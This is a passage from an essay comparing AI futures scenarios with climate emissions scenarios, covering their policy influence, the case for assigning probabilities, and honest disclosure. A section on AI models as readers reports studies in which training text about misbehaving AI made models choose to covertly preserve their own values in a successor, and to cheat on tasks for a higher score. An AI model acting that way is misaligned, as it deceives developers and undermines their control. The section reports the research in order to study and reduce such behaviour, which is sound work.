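Kokotajlo made the same point in Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), and said that the events in the story would be quite bad for humanity, but he expected governments to race anyway. Superintelligent AI systems might tell a president that they could transform the economy in one year without regulations but would need ten years with regulations, while China pressed ahead. He thought a president would be "very sympathetic to that argument". An official who reads a clear account of this reasoning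 may remember the argument for racing better than the warning against it.

The two endings may also have affected how people read the scenario. The writers finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown as a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, treats only the race as realistic and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Readers who agree are left with one path and may mistake it for the only possible future.

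Vance's public position seems to have changed little. In May 2026 he still described the government's policy as winning the AI race while protecting people, according to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). He did not link any decision to the scenario in either remark, so *AI 2027* counts as read and discussed, but not as acted on by the US government.

### Situational Awareness

An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, may have come closer to influencing policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, published it in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly match skilled people at most mental work by 2027 and surpass them soon afterwards. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development in a national project like the Manhattan Project, and he wanted America to keep a clear lead over China. Donald Trump's daughter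 Ivanka publicly recommended the essay that September.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to artificial general intelligence. The recommendation closely matches Aschenbrenner's essay, published only five months earlier. But people had compared AI to the Manhattan Project long before 2024, and commissioners who worried about China had their own reasons to want such a programme. A commissioner's account of how the recommendation came about could show whether the essay contributed. Without one, the evidence shows that the essay was read and discussed, but only suggests that it influenced the recommendation.

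Unlike the AI Futures Project, Aschenbrenner urged America to win the race he predicted. A government that followed his advice would help to make his prediction come true, and the prediction's accuracy would then be poor evidence that the race had been unavoidable.

### A scenario written to come true

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, AI would have become superintelligent (better than the best people at everything) in 2030 without government action. The American and Chinese governments agree to delay this until 2040 and to verify that both keep the agreement. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the proposal involves slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

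*AI 2040* is a normative scenario, so it has to be judged as advice. Unlike a forecast, it isn't wrong just because events turn out differently, since governments may ignore good advice. A critic has to ask how good the result would be if governments followed the plan, and what would happen if they tried and failed.

Rodriguez and Cox give the writers' own estimates. They put the chance that Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and the risk of catastrophe if it does at about 15%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk without any attempt is 50%, and that a failed attempt does no harm. With a 5% chance of success, trying reduces the risk to

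0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 50% = 48.25%

With a 20% chance of success, the plan reduces the risk to 43%. But that benefit disappears if a failed attempt adds more than 8.75 percentage points to the risk. With a 5% chance of success, the limit is only about 1.8 points. A plan that will probably fail can still be worth trying, but the consequences of failure matter much more. For example, if America shared its research with China and the agreement then collapsed, America would have lost some of its lead and gained little safety.

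The chance of success can also change, since the scenario was written to raise it. Kokotajlo had revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan before he spoke to the legal publication Lawfare. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the objection that the plan will never happen, and his replies to critics include "Not with that attitude". That reply has some force, since a treaty can look impossible mainly because each side expects the other to refuse. But it could defend any plan, so supporters still need to explain why these two governments would accept these terms.

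In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree to Plan A. He sees the bargain itself as the main problem, because fear of a common danger doesn't settle what each side gives up. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

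A commenter on the launch post raised a different political problem. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will think about AI much as AI safety researchers do. If they did, the commenter argued, they might take over the AI companies, an option the commenter said was missing from the plan.

Another objection on Mowshowitz's list is that the scenario mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. In the story, people hand control of the world to AI systems in 2040. Readers can't easily tell whether the writers consider that the best date, the latest one that politics would allow, or a regrettable compromise. A slower handover may also start to look unrealistic if even people who worry about AI safety propose 2040. Some critics similarly worry that the plan's emphasis on distrust between America and China could reinforce the belief that both countries must race.

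Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, Plan A, suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he encourages readers to ask whether a politician's proposal leads to a future at least as good. That is a useful question for someone who has no long-term plan. But Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices and that the plan succeeds, so almost any real proposal will look worse. A fairer comparison would include the chance that each plan fails.

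Events soon led the writers to reconsider part of their advice. Within a month of *AI 2040*'s launch, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own research on AI that improves itself, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then proposed ways to slow AI development within the US. It noted that *AI 2040* begins with an international agreement, but that in reality it might be better to start with domestic regulation. The letter came soon after the scenario, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't connect the two, so *AI 2040* counts as discussed.

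### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the leading AI company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that the announcement was part of a follow-up to Amodei's September essay in favour of slower development.

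Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and he doesn't mention a scenario in that passage.

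His concern about AI is also much older than *AI 2027*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016. He signed the employees' letter in the summer, and his essays share its language about "pacing the frontier", but the letter isn't a scenario, and the shared language doesn't show who influenced whom. Without evidence that a scenario influenced the delay, it can't count as a case of someone acting on one.

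The AI Futures Project responded the next day with an estimate of the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

The figure comes from the project's model of AI progress, which uses "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate programming, the project originally extrapolated METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer "coding uplift", how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast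 with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, so they work five times as fast. A modeller can estimate a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches a given level with and without the policy.

A six-week delay could set Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, because its other research continues in the meantime. Suppose the missing model would have made that research 6% faster, and the company catches up fully on everything else. It would then lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The 6% is invented for this example and isn't the project's input.

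Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to these waiting periods as well.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
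| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
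| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Repeated waits have a larger effect because they slow the research behind every new model. If a wait makes research 20% slower, 500 days of work takes 625 days. The delay is still far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that this is because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since both rely on the same group's modelling.

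Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can remove much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

The estimate also measures only part of what Amodei wanted. If better security prevents a rival from stealing the model, or if other companies copy Anthropic's caution, the benefit could be much greater than two or three days. But Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so six weeks would be far too short even if Anthropic used the time well.

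### AI models as readers

Language models are among the readers of AI scenarios, because they learn from text on the internet, including stories about how AI might behave. If most of those stories describe AI that deceives people or seizes power, a model that has learned to play the part of an AI assistant might behave the same way. Climate research has no equivalent, because the atmosphere doesn't learn from climate scenarios.

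This effect is easier to test than an effect on governments, because researchers can train similar models on different texts but can't repeat the Paris climate talks without RCP2.6. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text.

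They compared four versions. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they used a filter to remove most discussion of AI. It flagged about 9% of the web text, which they replaced with other text from the same collection. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's, often after considering the bad option and rejecting it.

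Tice and colleagues then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. They used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the questions from texts about AI safety. One question came from *AI 2027*, so that scenario has had at least one documented practical use, as material for a safety test. In the scenario, a system called Agent-4 has to decide how to align its successor. In the question, the model being tested has to choose between building a successor that accepts its developers' goals and building one that secretly preserves the model's own values.

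The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions based on articles and other online sources. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
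|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results are evidence that discussion of AI affects how models behave, but not that frightening scenarios do most of the harm. Extra text about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 percentage points on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed many kinds of text, so nobody can tell how much came from scenarios. The clearest result is that examples of good behaviour helped a great deal, including on questions without matching documents.

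The added text is also far more than any one scenario could supply. Each model given added documents received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, the equivalent of nearly 80,000 scenarios of 50,000 words (roughly 70,000 tokens) each. If *AI 2027* influences future models, it will probably do so through the many articles, discussions and stories that respond to it as well as through its own text.

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training, using example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with added text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

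The model with extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one after this further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. If so, removing every frightening story about AI could make later safety training less effective. Other research has found a similar benefit from including some toxic text in pretraining.

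Researchers at Anthropic had reported a related effect in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents in which Claude tended to cheat on tasks to earn a higher score, and the models became somewhat more likely to cheat in this way. Further training similar to that of a commercial model removed the most serious behaviour. The results support the idea that models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of AI, but suggest that thorough later training can weaken the effect.

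Neither experiment settles what would happen with the most capable models. The models in the main study were orders of magnitude smaller and only chose between two written answers. A model that picks the safe answer on a test may still behave badly on a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use to train models to reason, and had the resources for only one training run per version. Adding text about good behaviour also didn't prevent another known problem in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts behaving badly in general.

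The effect could be weaker in leading models because they receive much more training after pretraining. It could also be stronger, since some research suggests that what larger models learn in pretraining is harder to change.

If the effect carries over, AI companies may have an easier remedy than removing scenarios from their data. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the text about well-behaved AI only at the end, in an extra stage of one billion tokens, half of them artificial. After further training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received such text throughout. However, adding the text lowered average scores on seven standard tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

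## Probabilities and the misreading of extreme scenarios

Most scenarios come without probabilities, so readers have little help in deciding how seriously to take them. Climate researchers have argued since 2000 about whether to assign them. Without probabilities to guide them, many people spent about a decade treating RCP8.5, an extreme emissions path, as the future to expect.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

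The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presented 40 scenarios, which six modelling teams had built from four storylines about the 21st century. The report described all 40 as equally valid and gave none of them a probability. It also offered no best guess, because the writing team considered the future inherently unpredictable and expected people to disagree about which storyline was more likely.

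The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that the world first has to assess how likely warming is. The size of a risk depends on both the harm and its probability, so a planner who knows only the harm can't compare risks. Van Vuuren and Riahi, in *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, give the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth, which matters much less if the chance of a collision is one in a billion. Planners also can't wait for probabilities before they decide. An engineer has to choose a height for a sea wall, and will guess the probabilities if experts don't provide them. Schneider thought experts would guess better, because they know the subject and have techniques for correcting common errors of judgement.

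In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted to calculate probabilities for future warming. The IPCC had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios, so they assumed that all were equally likely. The result of such an assumption depends on what one counts. The IPCC sorted its scenarios into six groups across four storylines, and three of the groups belonged to A1, a storyline of rapid economic growth. A1 has a probability of 50% if the six groups are equally likely, but 25% if the four storylines are. The probability of A1's most fossil-intensive group then falls from 17% to 8%.

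Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, doubted that experts could do much better. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they called for researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. Physical laws will be the same in 2100, but nobody can derive the chance of a worldwide carbon tax in 2060 from past frequencies, so giving a percentage would make an expert's opinion look like a measurement.

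Schneider replied that scientists often have to estimate probabilities they can't measure for natural systems also. That is true, but they usually have more evidence. To estimate how strongly the climate responds to CO2, for example, researchers can compare their models with temperature records that go back to the 1850s.

Reflexivity is another difficulty, because governments might cut emissions in response to a high estimate. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call such behaviour "largely intractable in the context of prediction". But they considered the title's question unresolved, and thought the answer depended on the decision, the timescale and the analyst's training.

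Nakicenovic later helped to challenge the idea that planning has to begin with probabilities. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, describe climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or what counts as a good outcome. They suggest starting with a policy and looking for the futures in which it fails. For example, a new reservoir might work well unless rainfall drops by 30%, and a larger one might be worth the extra cost only if the chance of such a drop is above 10%. Two experts who put that chance at 20% and 60% would still both recommend the larger reservoir.

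This approach needs much less from experts than a full set of probabilities, but somebody still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 10%. An expert who put it at 5% would recommend the smaller reservoir. Lempert and colleagues accept this. They mainly warn that decision-makers tend to read false precision into any published distribution and take it as a true measure of what will happen. The IPCC (2007) summarised both positions without choosing between them.

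### Probabilities within a scenario

One compromise is to give probabilities that hold only within a scenario. Nobody can say with much confidence how fast the world economy will grow this century, partly because nobody knows whether countries will trade freely or restrict trade. If a scenario assumes rapid globalisation, the plausible range of growth rates narrows. Suppose the range is 1% to 3% a year in general, but 2% to 3% with globalisation. After a century, the economy at the top of the general range would be seven times as large as the one at the bottom. With globalisation, it would be only 2.7 times as large.

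Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, applied this method to the IPCC's four storylines. For each one they chose ranges for inputs such as population, income growth and oil resources, then drew random values and ran an energy model 750 times. Without climate policy, energy use in the model released 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century, or about 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of CO2. By the rule of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that would cause 1.3 to 4.1 °C of warming.

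Three of the four storylines gave strongly overlapping emissions, so a planner who cares only about total emissions has less reason to worry about which of those three is most likely. Where the ranges don't overlap, the planner still faces Schneider's problem and has to weigh the storylines without help. The ranges also come from expert judgement, but the compromise limits that judgement to questions experts can answer more sensibly, such as how fast incomes grow if trade expands.

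### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

The RCPs, which replaced the IPCC's older scenarios around 2010, also came without probabilities. The modellers behind RCP8.5 assumed a population of 12 billion, slow progress in saving energy and a worldwide shift to coal. In their scenario, yearly CO2 emissions reach about 105 billion tonnes by 2100, nearly twice the top of the current ScenarioMIP range. Van Vuuren and Riahi place RCP8.5 at the upper edge of the range in a comparison with more than 500 other published scenarios.

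Yet many researchers and journalists came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests that it would happen unless governments acted. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, notes that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies had focused on it.

The design of the set made this mistake easy. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so anyone who wanted to show a world without such policy had only that one to choose. It also suited climate modellers, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather.

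Mislabelling a scenario can badly distort a study's conclusions. Suppose that damage rises with the square of warming, that RCP8.5 leads to 4.3 °C, and that current policies would lead to 3 °C. A researcher who treats RCP8.5 as the expected future will estimate about twice the damage that current policies would cause, and will overstate how much damage stricter policies would prevent.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made the best-known criticism in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). They pointed out that reaching such emissions would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and argued that current policies were more likely to result in around 3 °C of warming. Mann (2020) objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasting their figure with the 3 to 5 °C usually cited from IPCC projections.

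Other scientists defended using RCP8.5. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), Christopher Schwalm and colleagues found that the world's total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5's, and they considered the scenario a good match until mid-century. Thawing tundra, wetlands and dying forests could also add greenhouse gases, so the world might reach RCP8.5's concentrations with lower human emissions. As with sea-level rise, some planners also need to know about the extreme case even if it is unlikely.

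These are good reasons to keep studying RCP8.5, but none of them makes it the expected outcome in 2100. Hausfather and Peters mainly objected to the label "business as usual". The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian climate service, sensibly separates the question of whether RCP8.5 represents business as usual from the question of who can still use it.

A probability might not have prevented the confusion. Researchers might have ignored it, and they would still have had only one path without climate policy. A second no-policy path with moderate emissions might have helped as much. But if the modellers had published even a rough judgement that most futures without climate policy would have lower emissions than the extreme path, researchers would have found it much harder to defend calling that path "business as usual".

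### What ScenarioMIP means by "plausible"

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring" and call plausibility a subjective judgement.

By that definition, calling a scenario implausible is a statement about its probability, although ScenarioMIP still publishes no probabilities. Some research groups have produced them for future emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues think this requires judgements that too few researchers in their field share. They leave the likelihood of their own scenarios to later research. A quarter of a century after Schneider's objection, EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) says that climate scenarios still almost never have probabilities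 and that this strongly limits their use.

A yes-or-no judgement can also make a small change of mind look dramatic. Suppose the organisers count anything below 2% as negligible, and their estimate for a scenario falls from 3% to 1%. They drop the scenario from the set, though they already thought it very unlikely. Someone who took the scenario for a forecast will conclude that scientists have admitted a huge error.

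Much of the public reaction in May 2026 followed that pattern. Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" on social media and attributed the change to the United Nations' top climate committee. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026), Trump and others on the right suggested that global warming therefore posed no significant threat. One Australian newspaper wrote that scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* explains that the IPCC had neither developed RCP8.5 nor called any scenario wrong. Even the geoscience magazine Eos attributed the scenario to the IPCC in its headline, *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*.

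Dropping the highest path didn't change how much warming any other path would cause. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026), who helped design the new set of paths, partly credits the change to efforts to cut emissions. Harvey (2026) reports in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* that the most optimistic path has been dropped too, because the world has not cut emissions fast enough to follow it.

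### How AI scenarios treat likelihood

The British Government Office for Science reasons much like Grubler and Nakicenovic. It treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain and assigns no likelihoods to its five scenarios. The real future may combine several of them, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

That problem is simple to solve, because the office sorts its scenarios into three trajectories for 2030 that barely overlap, and a forecaster could give each one a probability. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most tasks. In the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all tasks.

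The office does include some judgements of likelihood. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. This seems to make "Open Frontier", in which many developers are near the front, less likely than its presentation as one of five equal scenarios suggests, but the office leaves readers to infer this.

Its writers meant *AI 2027* as a prediction, but many readers misunderstood the year in the title. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the introduction. The note explained that 2027 had been the team's modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work), and that the medians were somewhat later.

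The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. They differ when a distribution is skewed, as forecasts of new technology usually are, because an invention can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. Here is an invented example:

| When AI reaches the milestone | Probability | Total so far |
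|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the single year with the highest probability. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking a later date had a 72% chance.

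A similar gap developed between the scenario's date and the team's forecasts. When work on the scenario began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

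Confusing the mode with the median later made the team's forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists press articles that compared the old modal year with newer medians or with results from a model set to median values. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay looks a year longer if it is measured from 2027, the old modal year. Some of the articles also implied that the team had been confident about 2027. The project rejects that, but admits that it hadn't reported its modes and medians very prominently.

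Choosing the mode, or most likely outcome, can distort a scenario's plot as well as its date. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland considers a world in which some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a story without any is less likely than not.

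Adding surprises also makes a scenario less likely, because any particular surprise is improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AI goals in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story contained five independent details with a 20% chance each, the chance that all five came true would be about 1 in 3,000. A probability for a whole detailed story is therefore not very informative. Probabilities are more useful for its main features, such as when AI automates research or whether governments intervene.

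### What AI changes in the dispute

Two differences between AI and climate support Grubler and Nakicenovic's position. In AI, a single powerful reader can respond to a forecast in a way that makes any published number inaccurate, as in the earlier example of a government that can stop a project. Estimates for AI also depend heavily on wording and change quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The second question adds the time needed to deploy the machines, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 69-year gap. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020.

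The short deadlines strengthen Schneider's case for assigning probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect emissions in their scenarios to differ fairly little until 2030, so a planner preparing for 2030 hardly needs to know which scenario is most likely. The three British trajectories for AI already differ widely by then. A ministry can't prepare fully for all of them, and it may have to hire staff or write a law before it can see which one is coming.

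Short deadlines also make forecasts easier to check. Nobody making a forecast for 2100 today is likely to learn how it turned out, but a forecast for the end of 2027 can be checked in 13 months. One result proves little, since an event with an 18% chance will sometimes happen. But forecasters could publish probabilities for dozens of smaller milestones and see whether those they called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of such a record among the field's main weaknesses.

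They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. They compare this to how military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. That is a good argument for having a plan, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on that plan. Two plausible, serious dangers may compete for the same budget, and then the asteroid example applies.

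Their advice to ask conditional questions is more helpful. A forecaster who can't say whether America and China will sign a treaty can still estimate how soon AI will automate most AI research if they don't. Conditions also limit reflexivity, as they do for climate scenarios. Rough probabilities are often enough. Suppose preparing for this automation costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of harm if it happened by 2029. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of automation by then is above 10%, so forecasters who put it at 15% and 60% don't need to resolve their disagreement.

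The case against giving a single probability for a distant outcome is therefore stronger for AI than for climate. So is the case for giving probabilities that cover the next few years and are based on stated assumptions about the main governments and companies. A set of AI scenarios with no probabilities of either kind repeats the IPCC's choice in 2000 to publish its emissions scenarios without them, with far less time to correct the results.

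### Whether readers of AI scenarios make the same mistake

The problems with RCP8.5 came from how people read and used it and had little to do with physics. This gives reason to expect that people will misread extreme AI scenarios in the same way, though the evidence so far supports only part of that expectation.

*AI 2027* shows that readers can take one possible future as a confident prediction even when the writers warn them. The introduction called the story "one of many possible futures", and a footnote gave the later median dates. But *AI 2027* had a date in its title, and it was much closer to what its writers expected than RCP8.5 was to the middle of the published range. Its readers overlooked the uncertainty in a forecast, which is a little different from mistaking an extreme case for the expected one.

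The British scenarios would be a better test, since they include an extreme case, "Take-Off", with no assigned probability. There is no clear example yet of officials treating it as the expected future, though the current version of the scenarios is only six months old. The design of the set also removes one cause of the confusion over RCP8.5. All five scenarios leave out action by the UK government, so nobody can mistake the most extreme one for the only one without new policy. AI also has no large body of impact research that relies on a single scenario, although that could change if departments adopt the set as their common baseline and begin to favour the most dramatic one.

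Readers might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an extreme scenario. Rising seas in a very hot world are easy to imagine, but AI that outperforms every expert by 2030 may strike an official as science fiction. Without a probability, that official may plan for "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and little has to change. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on futures that are comfortable and seem probable. As with climate scenarios, readers who aren't given probabilities will supply their own, but it is much harder to predict which scenario they will favour.

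Before publishing, scenario writers could test whether labels change how likely readers think a scenario is meant to be. For its first set of scenarios, described in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the British Government Office for Science commissioned research on public perceptions. A more direct test would give the same scenario to three groups of officials: one with no label, one with a warning that it isn't a prediction, and one with a rough probability. The labels would have failed if all three groups gave the same answer when asked how likely the writers thought the scenario was.

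## Incentives to mislead and to conceal

Anyone judging how likely a scenario is needs honest evidence, but the people with the best evidence about AI often gain or lose money depending on what others believe. Their data may therefore be false or selective, and outsiders can correct that only by measuring for themselves. A writer may also shape a scenario to serve an interest even when every figure in it is true, so readers need to know what the writer stands to gain. Some true information is dangerous to publish, so more openness could also do harm.

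### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

Climate researchers have long faced companies that profit from doubt. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared projections by the oil company's scientists with the warming that followed. The 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers it examined contained 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Ten of the 16 (63%) agreed with later warming within the margin of error. Some were high and low versions of the same projection, and if each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83%) agreed. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, much like those of academic and government scientists.

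A projection with wide error bars passes that test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that is no more accurate than assuming no warming scores zero. If a model projects warming of 0.25 °C per decade and the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, the model's error is a quarter of the error from assuming no warming, so it scores 75%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72% to 75%, depending on the method. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

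Company scientists had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so a sceptical reader may discount their claims about ExxonMobil's motives. Their accuracy figures are easier to trust because anyone can repeat the comparison using the public documents and temperature records.

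ExxonMobil's financial interest affected what executives told the public, but it evidently didn't distort the projections its scientists reported, half of which appeared in peer-reviewed papers. The company knew no more than academic and government scientists did, so people who distrusted it could get the same facts elsewhere. Leading AI companies, by contrast, know things about their own systems that outsiders can't look up.

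### How the atmosphere exposed a banned gas

Climate researchers can also catch emitters who report false figures. The best example concerns CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, which destroys ozone and warms the climate. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end production by 2010, and reported production was close to zero from 2006.

Scientists can estimate emissions without asking any factory, using a simple balance:

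emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount in the air

If sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year and the amount in the air falls by only 46,000 tonnes, then 54,000 tonnes must have entered the air that year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions stayed near 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, then averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but leaks seemed unlikely to explain such a large increase.

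Changes in air circulation could have misled the researchers, because CFC-11 breaks down only after winds carry it high into the atmosphere. Their simulations suggested that these changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia.

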